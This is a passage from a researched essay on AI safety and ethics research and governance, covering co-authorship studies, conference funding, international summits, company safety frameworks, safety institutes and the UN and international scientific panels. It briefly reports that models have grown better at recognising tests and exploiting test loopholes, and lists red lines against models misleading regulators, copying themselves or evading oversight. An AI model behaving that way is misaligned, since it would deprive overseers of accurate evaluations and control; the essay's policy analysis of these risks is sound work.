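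The researchers collected every paper that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking", or 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "predictive policing". In a trial on 225 papers whose topic was already known, this found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers. It also let in many irrelevant papers, so they had a language model read each title and abstract and decide whether safety or ethics was the main topic. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

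Each paper's score is the number of safety keywords divided by the number of all matching keywords. By this measure, 45% of the papers were pure safety (a score of 1), 46% were pure ethics (a score of 0) and 9% were mixed (anything in between).

The filter has weaknesses. The language model agreed with human annotators on more than 90% of 120 test decisions, but it kept 98% of the ICLR papers that had passed the keyword stage and only 53% of the NeurIPS ones. The conferences are similar, so subject matter does not easily explain the gap. The safety list also includes very general words, such as "testing" and "validation", so a paper on bias in hiring software that mentions testing could easily count as mixed.

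Roytburg and Miller linked authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. They report that 83% of these links join people on the same side, compared with roughly half if co-authors had paired up at random. On its face this is strong evidence of a divide, and they call the structure "deeply insular" in their abstract.

The way authors were labelled makes the 83% figure hard to trust. Among the 4,564 authors with two or more papers, 27% had written only pure safety papers, 22% had written only pure ethics papers, and the other 51% were mixed. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never be linked, because their joint paper would have to be both pure safety and pure ethics. The 17% of links between the two sides must therefore involve mixed authors whom Roytburg and Miller assigned to one side. So the 83% can't describe only people who work exclusively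 on safety or exclusively on ethics, contrary to their claim.

The labelling method also raises the share of same-side links, even if researchers pay no attention to field when they choose partners. An author's label comes from the author's papers, and co-authors share at least one. Two people who wrote all their papers together will always have the same label. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks in which they had shuffled the labels at random, but shuffling breaks the connection between shared papers and shared labels, so it can't correct for this. Labelling each author only by papers written without the co-author in question would be a fairer test.

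The study also gives little reason to think that a special group of go-betweens holds safety and ethics research together, or that contact between the fields would collapse without them. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, appeared in 58% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers, and the top 5% appeared in 88%. But the figures were almost as high, 53% and 86%, when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled. People with many co-authors are central to any such network, whatever they work on.

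The distances between researchers suggest a modest gap between the safety and ethics groups. Within five steps, 17% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 24% of safety–safety pairs and 15% of ethics–ethics pairs. An ethics researcher was therefore slightly more likely to be connected within five steps to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. At seven steps, the difference between cross-group and same-group pairs was no longer statistically significant.

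Few individual papers use the vocabulary of both fields, but about half of repeat authors have used both at some point. That looks more like a division of labour than a split between separate groups of researchers, although the loose keywords may account for some of the overlap.

Studies of conference papers also leave out journal articles, preprints, company reports and most workshop papers. Records of shared authorship don't show who reads whom, or which conversations changed someone's mind without leading to a paper. Roytburg and Miller's network omits the 78% of authors with a single paper. Many of these are presumably newcomers, whom conferences are supposed to draw into a field. Some may have left the subject after one paper, while others had only just arrived when the data ended.

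IASEAI tries to bring AI safety and AI ethics researchers together. Roytburg and Miller, who wrote their paper for its community, welcome the effort but point out that its call for papers still tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. They want joint tracks, mixed review panels, and events that require technical and social scientists to write together.

### Whose data, whose views

FAccT's members have studied their own conference unusually closely, and much of what they found is unflattering. In *WEIRD FAccTs*, Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues (2023) examined the 416 papers from its first five years. Of the 128 papers for which they could identify the countries of the people studied, 84% studied only people from Western countries, and 63% studied only people from the United States. At CHI, a large conference on how people use computers, 76% of comparable papers studied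 only Westerners.

These percentages describe the people in the data, who may be quite different from those at the conference. Much of the imbalance comes from researchers using whatever data is convenient. Seventy per cent of the papers relied entirely on ready-made datasets, often the same few. A US dataset on adults' incomes was used in 23 papers, and COMPAS, a set of American records for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, was used in 21. Septiandri and colleagues credit researchers who ran their own interviews and surveys with adding what diversity there was, but the difference in Western share between their papers and those using ready-made datasets was not statistically significant.

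The narrowness matters because a safeguard that works in one society may fail in another. Septiandri and colleagues cite research on phone privacy in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, where women in particular may find it socially unacceptable to refuse relatives who ask to use their phones. A screen lock then does little to protect their privacy, and being able to delete individual items may help more. A designer who had tested only with American users would probably not think of this.

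There is less evidence about the participants. Laufer and colleagues emailed 918 FAccT authors, reviewers and organisers, and 60 (6.5%) replied. Of the 54 who described their politics, two-thirds chose "liberal" and nobody chose "conservative" or "libertarian". With so few replies, these figures can't be taken as proportions for the whole community. Still, if conservatives were common at FAccT, one or two would probably have appeared among the 54. Their absence could handicap researchers who hope to persuade legislators of every party.

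Dudy and colleagues tried a more open method in 2025. At that year's FAccT conference in Athens, six people wrote 33 statements about what the conference was or should be. Members then voted on these online and added more. In total, 128 people voted on 59 statements. They broadly accepted that the conference leaned towards the United States and the West. Local meetings for people who could not get visas had 71% support, with nobody voting against, and 68% wanted prices that varied with a country's income. The 2026 chairs scheduled their final decisions early enough to give authors time to apply for visas, though this doesn't help people who can't get one.

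### Company money

Technology companies help fund and organise the conferences where researchers criticise their products. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, list Google DeepMind, Facebook, Microsoft, IBM, Twitter and OpenAI among FAccT's sponsors in 2021, alongside charities such as the Ford Foundation. At least nine members of FAccT's steering committee worked for technology firms. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), which compares Big Tech's funding of research with Big Tobacco's, reports that at least two of the biggest technology firms had been top-tier sponsors of NeurIPS since 2015. All but one of the ethics or fairness workshops it covers had an organiser with a current or recent Big Tech affiliation.

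Some collaboration between companies and universities is normal in AI research. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2024) examined 20,549 papers from AAAI and another general AI conference between 2010 and 2023, and found that 9% had both university and company authors. The content of these papers did not differ significantly from that of the rest. But critics worry about the papers' conclusions, and two papers on the same topic can reach opposite ones.

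Young and colleagues center their argument on one paper, which FAccT published in 2021. Pymetrics, which sells software for screening job applicants, paid researchers at Northeastern University to audit its product. The company set the criteria, and four of the paper's eight authors were its employees, including the chief executive. The audit tested whether the software met an American guideline that no group's selection rate should fall below 80% of the highest group's rate, and found that it did. One of the university authors sat on FAccT's executive committee at the time of publication.

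The published paper discloses the funding and the limits on the work. The arrangement also gave the researchers access to source code that outsiders normally never see. Young and colleagues object that the company chose a narrow definition of fairness, but they do not show that any result was wrong. They add that an unfavourable audit would probably never have been submitted, and that Pymetrics went on to advertise its product as "independently audited". They say FAccT lent weight to that advertising by accepting the paper. However, the company post they cite dates from May 2020, so Pymetrics was promoting the audit before FAccT published it.

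Their criticism of the review process is harder to answer. Reviewers did not see names or affiliations, so they may not have known that the company's chief executive was an author. Anonymity protects unknown researchers from snobbery, but it also hides conflicts of interest. Under FAccT's current submission rules (2026), authors must still leave out the section on competing interests until a paper has been accepted, so readers learn who funded the work only after the reviewers have made their decision. Letting area chairs, but not reviewers, see the disclosures would solve much of this.

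There is some evidence that sponsors have not completely captured the same conference. In 2021, when Google DeepMind was a sponsor, it published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a critique of large language models that, according to Young and colleagues, Google had tried to censor. Sponsorship may still have subtler effects, such as discouraging people from choosing certain subjects, that nobody can detect by reading the published papers. Young and colleagues point to medicine for evidence that funding skews a whole literature, since many reviews there have found that company-sponsored drug trials favour the sponsor.

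FAccT's members disagree on how to handle corporate funding. An online vote that Dudy and colleagues organised showed much more division than a town-hall meeting in 2025, where a speaker who raised concerns about the funding received a standing ovation. In the vote, 72% opposed and 3% supported a statement that proposed cutting sponsorship by ending financial support for attendees. Company money can help people attend who otherwise could not afford to, so a conference that gives it up may become more independent but less diverse.

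### Should NeurIPS speak for the scientists?

These weaknesses bear on a proposal to give conferences a much larger role, which Rishi Bommasani of Stanford makes in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*. Thousands of researchers produce evidence, and he thinks the Safety Report summarises it best, but he argues that no institution gets scientists to agree on what the evidence means for policy. He thinks NeurIPS could do this better than a government summit or a smaller conference, because it has great prestige among researchers and more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024.

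His model is the IPCC, the UN's climate panel. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau selects among them for expertise and a balance of regions and disciplines. The experts try to reach agreement through discussion, without voting. Where they can't, they use standard terms for degrees of uncertainty and record the dissent. For NeurIPS he suggests starting with cheap trials: a working group that meets all year, a special track for papers that survey scientific opinion or examine conflicting evidence, and debates with surveys of researchers before and after.

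He has narrow technical questions in mind. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them with tools "reflecting the state of the art", but researchers have not agreed which tests qualify. Another dispute is over which models the rules should cover. President Biden's executive order on AI covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Training compute is easy to measure, but some researchers consider it a poor guide to danger. Data on how people use a model may be a better guide, but regulators would find it harder to get.

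Bommasani expects some people to object that a scientific conference should stay out of policy, and he replies that NeurIPS already publishes policy papers and has widened its scope many times. He also expects the objection that AI researchers disagree too much. His reply is that climate scientists did too, and that people with opposed views of the future can still agree on things like the need for better measurement.

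Independence is a more serious difficulty. Bommasani acknowledges that industry is prominent among NeurIPS's attendees, leaders and funders, and believes the conference could manage this in much the same way as it manages conflicts of interest in paper review. But the review rules are designed for individual cases, such as a reviewer who receives a colleague's paper. If a working group had to recommend a legal threshold, a large share of the profession would have an employer or funder with a stake in the answer, and excluding everyone in that position would remove much of the expertise.

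The size of NeurIPS is also less of an advantage than it seems. By Roytburg and Miller's count, only about 7% of its papers concern safety or ethics. Most attendees have no special knowledge of which safety tests are valid, whereas the IPCC chooses its authors for their expertise in the subject they assess. The work would fall to a small, carefully selected group, which other institutions could also assemble.

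FAccT's online vote gives a rough idea of what a mass survey can achieve. Members agreed that the conference should be open and welcoming, but were divided over corporate funding and free places for students. Only 9 of the 128 voters came back to consider statements added after their first visit. Bommasani concedes that the search for consensus can lead the IPCC to play down extreme possibilities, and that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. His method would therefore probably work best on measurement and worst on estimating how likely a catastrophe is.

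Part of his argument is also out of date. He wrote before the UN Panel existed and doubted in a footnote that its future was secure, but it has since published its preliminary report. He warns that several bodies seeking consensus in parallel may divide scientists, and a full NeurIPS process would now carry that risk.

The surveys are the part of his plan most worth trying. NeurIPS could ask researchers who work on evaluation which tests they trust, publish the answers with each respondent's type of employer, and leave the Safety Report and the UN Panel to use the results. Researchers in language processing, a neighbouring field, ran a similar survey of their colleagues in 2022 on contested questions, including the influence of industry.

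## What have the government summits and the scientists' dialogues across borders produced?

Only a government can make a company run the safety tests that researchers agree to trust. Governments have held four international summits on AI since November 2023, and none has produced a binding rule. The summits did lead to government institutes that test AI models, written safety promises from 20 companies, and the Safety Report. Scientists from China and the West have held their own meetings, where they agreed on stricter limits than any summit has.

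### From Bletchley to New Delhi

| Summit | Main text | Endorsed by | Major AI powers missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | 10 countries and the EU | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | United States, United Kingdom |
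| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | None |

Britain deliberately invited a mixed group to the first summit, and those who came included Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, and a Chinese vice-minister of science and technology. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, records their governments' agreement that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through misuse or because people fail to control them. The governments were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. This was a lot for rivals to agree on at a first meeting, and it helped that the declaration required no particular policy and left each country free to regulate according to its "national circumstances".

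Britain and South Korea hosted a follow-up summit six months later. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) records that ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, while 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement by ministers. China signed neither. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the ministers also agreed to work with companies and researchers on proposals for handling severe risks, in time for the next summit. The main task was to decide how capable a model must be before it counts as a severe risk. The statement from that summit, held in Paris, contains no such threshold.

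By the Paris summit, safety was no longer the main subject. The summit's statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published in full, has six priorities, including jobs, environmental sustainability, wider access to AI and avoiding market concentration. It mentions safety mainly in lists of desirable qualities and in a paragraph praising the two earlier summits. The new US administration still refused to sign. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports a speech in which Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry" and asked governments to put growth ahead of safety.

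Britain's refusal was more surprising, since it had started the series. A government spokesperson complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and avoided the harder questions about national security. In the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment*, the philosopher John Tasioulas instead attributed the refusal to Britain's wish to stay aligned with the United States and its preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington, but a year later both countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which offers even less on governance and national security. Tasioulas's explanation is therefore probably closer to the truth.

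India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists the endorsers of that declaration, who include Iran and Israel, Russia and Ukraine, and China and the United States. Such broad agreement was possible because the text requires so little of them. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times. It never uses "risk" or "safety", though "safety" occurs about a dozen times in the Bletchley Declaration and four times in the Paris statement. Counting words is crude, but the result matches what people at the summit noticed. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, that participants had discussed dangers from child safety to loss of control "in the corridors", but that none of this reached the official outcome.

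The summit was more successful at attracting investment. India's electronics minister said he expected more than $200 billion in investment in AI and related technology within two years. That figure warrants some caution because the two largest Indian pledges that Nolan reports cover longer periods, with $110 billion from Reliance over seven years and $100 billion from Adani until 2035.

The summits moved away from safety partly because of the change of government in Washington. At New Delhi the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected centralised oversight of AI and encouraged other countries to build on American technology. The hosts also set the theme, and a government hoping to attract data centres has little reason to fill the programme with warnings. The guest list also grew, and most of the countries that joined after Bletchley have no leading AI developer to regulate.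 Many care more about access to computing power and to models that work in their own languages. For these countries the later summits were probably more relevant than the first, though people who worry about catastrophic risk tend to describe the change as decline.

Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21–22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and lists safe use and prosperity as priorities, so safety may return to the official text. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, is helping to shape the programme. Swissinfo (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028. Although AI development has not slowed down, the gap between summits has grown each time, from six months between Bletchley and Seoul to sixteen between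 New Delhi and Geneva.

### Did the companies keep their Seoul promises?

The easiest summit promise to check came from companies. At Seoul, 16 AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. The framework is a written policy on how the company will test its most advanced models for severe risks and what it will do about the results.

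*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) sets out the main terms. The company must assess risks throughout a model's life, define thresholds beyond which a risk is intolerable, and explain how it will stay below them. If it can't, it must commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". A company might, for example, set a threshold at the point where a model could give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. Once tests show that a new model has reached that point, the company has to add protections, such as filters on the model's answers and better security against theft, and hold the model back if the protections don't work.

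METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* keeps the most widely used count:

| What the company had published | Companies |
|---|---|
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NAVER, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Something narrower | IBM, Samsung |
| Nothing | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

So 12 of the 20 published a framework. METR later added revised versions from OpenAI and xAI, but the same six companies were missing, including all three Chinese signatories. Chinese developers have a separate set of safety commitments, which METR describes in its reading list as mirroring the Seoul ones.

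The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test and found less compliance. It examined the 16 original signatories just after the deadline and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The ten included Meta and xAI, which METR lists as having published. The two counts are compatible because METR checks whether a document exists, while the Midas Project checked whether the company had done everything it promised. xAI, for instance, had at first released only a draft.

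The companies made their promises to governments, but both counts come from non-profits. Neither group is neutral, since The Midas Project campaigns for stricter corporate accountability and METR writes model frameworks and offers to help companies with their own. But their leanings matter little for the basic figure of 12, because anyone can check whether a company has posted a document on its website.

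It is harder to say how many of those 12 frameworks exist because of Seoul. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the summit, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, notes that the Seoul commitments drew on them. The November 2025 update to the Safety Report, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), found that companies had announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025, which fits a deadline in February of that year. Some of the other nine companies would probably have published something eventually, since customers and regulators were starting to ask. Still, Seoul seems to have spread the practice beyond the first three companies, to the point that a large developer without a framework had to explain why.

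The documents are weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used noncommittal phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate", even for decisions as serious as pausing development. Several measure their risk relative to competitors' models, so when one company lowers its standards, the others have a reason to follow.

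The scores are low partly because of the benchmark. Nuclear operators have had decades to develop their procedures, and one of the scorers, Siméon Campos, also led the work on the benchmark. A company may also behave better or worse than its own document suggests. I would put more weight on another of their figures, 54%, which is what a company would score if it copied the best practice of its 12 peers on every criterion. Each part of that framework already exists somewhere in the industry, so a company would struggle to argue that any one of them is impractical.

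Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without explaining why. Revisions are common, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Frequent changes may be sensible when the models change this fast, but they also show that companies can rewrite the rules they promised to follow.

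Legislators have since given the frameworks some legal force. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to submit a framework to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating it, though Stelling and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows what would count as a violation. The central promise from Seoul is now law in two places, but it is harder to show that the summit influenced those laws, because legislators could have taken the idea directly from the companies that invented it.

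Having a framework does not guarantee good practice either. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three companies. Two of them, xAI and Mistral, had signed the Seoul commitments. xAI has a framework, while METR lists Mistral as having none. The third company, DeepSeek, never signed.

### The network of safety institutes

Britain launched the first government AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit, according to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, and the United States announced one the same week. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada followed within about a year. The institutes' technical staff test advanced models, sometimes before release, and study how to make such tests reliable.

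In November 2024 ten members formed an international network of AI safety institutes: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain's institute has replaced "safety" with "security" in its title, and the American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new names reflect the same political shift as the summits, but the testing has continued.

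Members met in San Diego in 2025, alongside NeurIPS, to work out what they agreed on. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises the results. Members agreed that testers should decide what they want to find out before they design a test, report their methods so that others can repeat it, and give the uncertainty in their results. Testers should also match the test to its purpose, pushing a model as hard as a skilled hacker would to learn whether it could help one, and using it as ordinary users do to learn how well it serves them. Members also agreed on testing in several languages.

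Much of this is basic scientific practice, and the open questions are more revealing. Members had not settled whether every test should start from a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm. They were unsure how much detail to publish, since a full description of a dangerous test may help someone reproduce the danger. They also did not know how best to test complete AI systems, which combine a model with tools and other software.

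Even so, the network is doing part of the job that Bommasani wanted NeurIPS to take on, and it has paid staff to do it, though it has no power to stop a company from releasing a model. Britain, the coordinator for 2026, planned to turn the points of agreement into more detailed guidance.

Britain might have created its institute without a summit, because it had set up a taskforce on advanced AI earlier in 2023. The summits probably made more difference elsewhere. Several governments built similar bodies within a year of Bletchley, and leaders agreed at Seoul to connect them. It seems unlikely that so many would have chosen the same model so quickly without the summits to prompt them.

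### Scientists from rival countries

Scientists can discuss limits that their governments are not ready to negotiate. In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, a small group met at Ditchley Park, an English country house, for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, convened the meeting with Stuart Russell and two senior researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. Participants called on governments to require registration of models above a certain level of capability. They also wanted developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

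The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced the best-known result, a list of five red lines:

- No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
- No system should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
- No system should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction.
- No system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own.
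- No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could cross the other lines.

Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, signed, as did Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar who advises the Chinese government on AI governance. Some of the red lines would be harder to enforce than others. A tester can check whether a model is able to break into a network unaided, but deciding when a system has "unduly" increased its influence takes judgement. The lines on copying and cyberattacks also apply to what a system *can* do, so a developer could cross them in the laboratory before any harm occurs. To enforce them, a regulator would need access to models before release.

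At the third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, the scientists discussed the institutions this would require. They asked states to prepare jointly for AI emergencies, to make developers demonstrate that their systems are safe, and to fund research on verification, meaning ways for one country to check that another is keeping an agreement. In Shanghai in July 2025, they again asked for safety assurances from developers before deployment and for red lines that countries could verify.

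The statement that ministers signed at Seoul, ten weeks after the Beijing meeting, matches the scientists' red lines more closely than any other government text. It identifies severe risks from models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, or evade human oversight through deception or by copying themselves without permission. The overlap is considerable, but Anthropic and OpenAI had covered several of the same dangers in their 2023 frameworks, and the ministers may have taken them from there. China did not sign the statement, so it was not an agreement between the rivals whom the scientists had brought together.

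The American and Chinese presidents agreed on one limit in November 2024, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That limit was not among the five from Beijing. The dialogues may have made such conversations easier by showing that experts on both sides took the dangers seriously, but there is no direct public evidence of this.

Singapore's government chose a less contentious subject, research priorities. In April 2025 it hosted more than 100 researchers from 11 countries, including China and the United States, to agree on what safety research the world needs. The resulting Singapore Consensus divides the work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and keeping control of systems after their release. The list resembles the four research problems that Russell and colleagues set out after the Puerto Rico conference, and Russell and Max Tegmark helped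 with both.

The Singapore Consensus is more original on what rivals can safely share. Sharing a method that makes models more capable gives a competitor an advantage, but each side benefits if the other also uses a method for detecting that a model has escaped its operator's control. The same is true of research on verification. Agreeing on priorities is easy, though, and the test of the Consensus will be whether the participating countries fund joint work on them.

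### Are the summits only for show?

Critics say the summits let politicians and companies look responsible without giving anything up. Jimmy Pham of The Midas Project warned that companies could benefit from the reputation that safety promises bring without keeping the promises. Some policymakers at New Delhi told Nolan that the event often felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering. There is plenty of evidence for the critics' view. The ministers' plan for thresholds does not appear in the Paris statement, eight of the 20 companies had still not published a full framework well after the deadline, and no summit text sets a penalty for either failure.

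Defenders can reply that international rules usually start with voluntary steps. In New Delhi, companies promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to test those systems in more languages. Russell called it a good sign that they made any commitments at all, and hoped this would lead to binding agreements. Defenders can also point out that few officials had a common way of talking about "frontier AI" or safety frameworks before 2023, and that both ideas now shape legislation.

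The company commitments made in Seoul support part of each side's case. They had no enforcement mechanism, and many signatories ignored the deadline. But they were specific enough for outsiders to check, and legislators later attached penalties to very similar requirements. Promises without a date or a required document would have been much harder to check or write into law.

The institutes are better evidence for the defenders, because they have budgets and staff and have kept working while the politics changed. But they depend on governments, which can rename, redirect or close them.

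Of these results, the Safety Report depended most on the summits. Governments at Bletchley asked Bengio to lead it, and it is hard to name another body that would have commissioned an assessment backed by so many countries in 2023. The second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), came out shortly before the New Delhi summit, but the declaration governments adopted there does not mention it.

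## How do the international scientific panels on AI work, and what have they delivered?

The Safety Report is one of two international scientific assessments of AI. The other comes from the UN Panel, which published its first findings in July 2026. Both resemble the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, except that governments do not have to approve their summaries line by line. The experts can therefore write more quickly and bluntly, but governments may find it easier to ignore them.

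### How experts write the Safety Report

Britain, as host of the Bletchley summit, commissioned the first report from Bengio. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) contains the rules for it, which give most of the power to the chair. As chair, Bengio decides what the report covers, chooses the writers and has the final say on the wording. The writers may cite research that has not been peer reviewed, because the field moves too fast to wait, but they may not recommend policies.

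Countries take part mainly by each nominating one adviser to an Expert Advisory Panel, which meets at least twice during the work on a report and comments on drafts. The chair tries to get the advisers to agree, and decides himself if they can't. An adviser who still objects to the near-final text can have the objection recorded in a footnote or an appendix.

According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), a team of more than 30 wrote the second edition, and outside specialists read the early chapters. The full draft then went to the national advisers, to a group of senior researchers that included Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu, and to companies and civil society groups. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the reviewers, which gave them a chance to correct mistakes about their own systems. The writers used the comments they thought appropriate,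 so nobody outside the team could insist on a change.

The advisers include both scientists and officials. In July 2025 the list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice included Canada's chief science adviser, Sony's chief technology officer for Japan, and a lawyer from the US Commerce Department. The second edition, published seven months later, lists 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN as nominating bodies, but no longer lists the United States, the country with the most leading AI developers. The encyclopedia article *International AI Safety Report* cites a TIME story from that month headlined "U.S. Withholds Support From Global AI Safety Report". Under the report's rules, the United States could not delay publication or remove a sentence.

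The report depends on Britain for its secretariat. The UK government (2025) agreed to provide one until the participating countries choose a long-term international home, and its technology department, DSIT, expected talks at the UN and among the AI safety institutes to inform that choice. A year later the secretariat was still at the UK AI Security Institute, now together with Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded.

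### Why one report a year was too slow

An interim version came out in May 2024. Britain's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, described it as a first attempt by representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN to sum up what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses. The interim version also noted where scientists disagreed. The full version was due in the last quarter of 2024 but appeared on 29 January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit.

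By autumn 2025 Bengio had concluded that a yearly publication could not keep up. In the foreword to the First Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, published that October, he wrote that significant changes can happen within months or even weeks. The update covered models that had learned to reason step by step and work alone for longer, and the implications for biological risks, cybersecurity and human oversight. A second update followed in November, on risk management and technical safeguards. Developers had better methods for training safer models and monitoring their output, but it was often uncertain how much harm these methods prevented.

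A figure on AI capabilities that is correct in one annual report can be badly wrong before the next one appears. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites a study which found that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, tasks become between three and eight times longer over twelve months.

For the second full edition, published in February 2026, Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise from the most capable systems. They sort these risks into three groups. Malicious use includes fraud, cyberattacks and help with weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable answers and loss of human control. Systemic risks are wider effects on society, such as job losses and growing dependence on AI for decisions.

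Some of their most important findings were that models had become better at telling a test from real use and at exploiting loopholes in the tests, so a developer could miss a dangerous ability before release. The writers also used new forecasting research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to describe several paths to 2030, and considered a slowdown, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration all plausible. That range is frustrating for officials who have to plan a budget, but a single forecast would have hidden the uncertainty.

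### The evidence dilemma

The Safety Report's idea that others most readily repeat is the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to interpret. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, the harm may come first.

Biological weapons are a good example. In 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would give a novice meaningful help in making such a weapon. Nobody had shown that the models would do so, and a proper trial is slow and difficult to run. The companies released the models with additional safeguards, a modest precaution that averted a disaster if the danger was real but otherwise needlessly hindered legitimate biologists.

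One partial solution, which India's electronics minister mentions in a foreword to the second edition, is an "if-then" commitment, such as the thresholds in the companies' safety frameworks. Deciding on precautions in advance makes it harder to explain away bad news. Such a commitment still requires a test that works, which is less certain if models can recognise that they are being tested. Another option is to collect better evidence, since a rule that requires companies to report incidents is useful even if the incidents turn out to be minor.

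The UN Panel adopted both the phrase and the argument, citing the Safety Report. But in its summary and press release, the Panel stresses only the danger of waiting, which is that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late. It acknowledges later in its report that deciding now means deciding on thin evidence. Without that second risk, a dilemma that is neutral about when to act becomes an argument for acting now.

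### How governments created the UN Panel

In 2023 the UN Secretary-General convened a temporary group, the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, to consider how countries should cooperate on the technology. The United Nations' *FAQ* describes this group as policy-oriented, in contrast to the scientific panel that came later. The group's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, proposed the scientific panel and a dialogue open to every country. UN members committed to both in the Global Digital Compact in September 2024.

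They then needed almost a year to agree on the details. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for 134 developing countries, gives an account of the talks for the Council on Foreign Relations. Developing countries wanted governments to have some link to the Panel, so they could give it administrative guidance and play a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel through which governments might influence the science. Almost everyone wanted to protect the Panel from large technology companies, and many also wanted it protected from the UN's own agencies, which compete for money and mandates. Oweke was a party to the dispute, but his account isn't especially flattering to either side.

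The General Assembly adopted the result, resolution 79/325, by consensus on 26 August 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) contains these main rules:

- Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff are not eligible.
- The annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the Panel may add shorter thematic briefs whenever it sees a need.
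- Its members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country.
- Candidates must disclose any conflict of interest, and members must keep their disclosures up to date.
- Military AI is outside its remit.

The resolution doesn't specify how the members should draft a report, get it reviewed or settle disagreements. According to Oweke, governments could not agree on this and chose vague wording to get the resolution passed. The UN Panel's members had to work out the rules themselves, whereas at the IPCC a plenary of all member states decides them.

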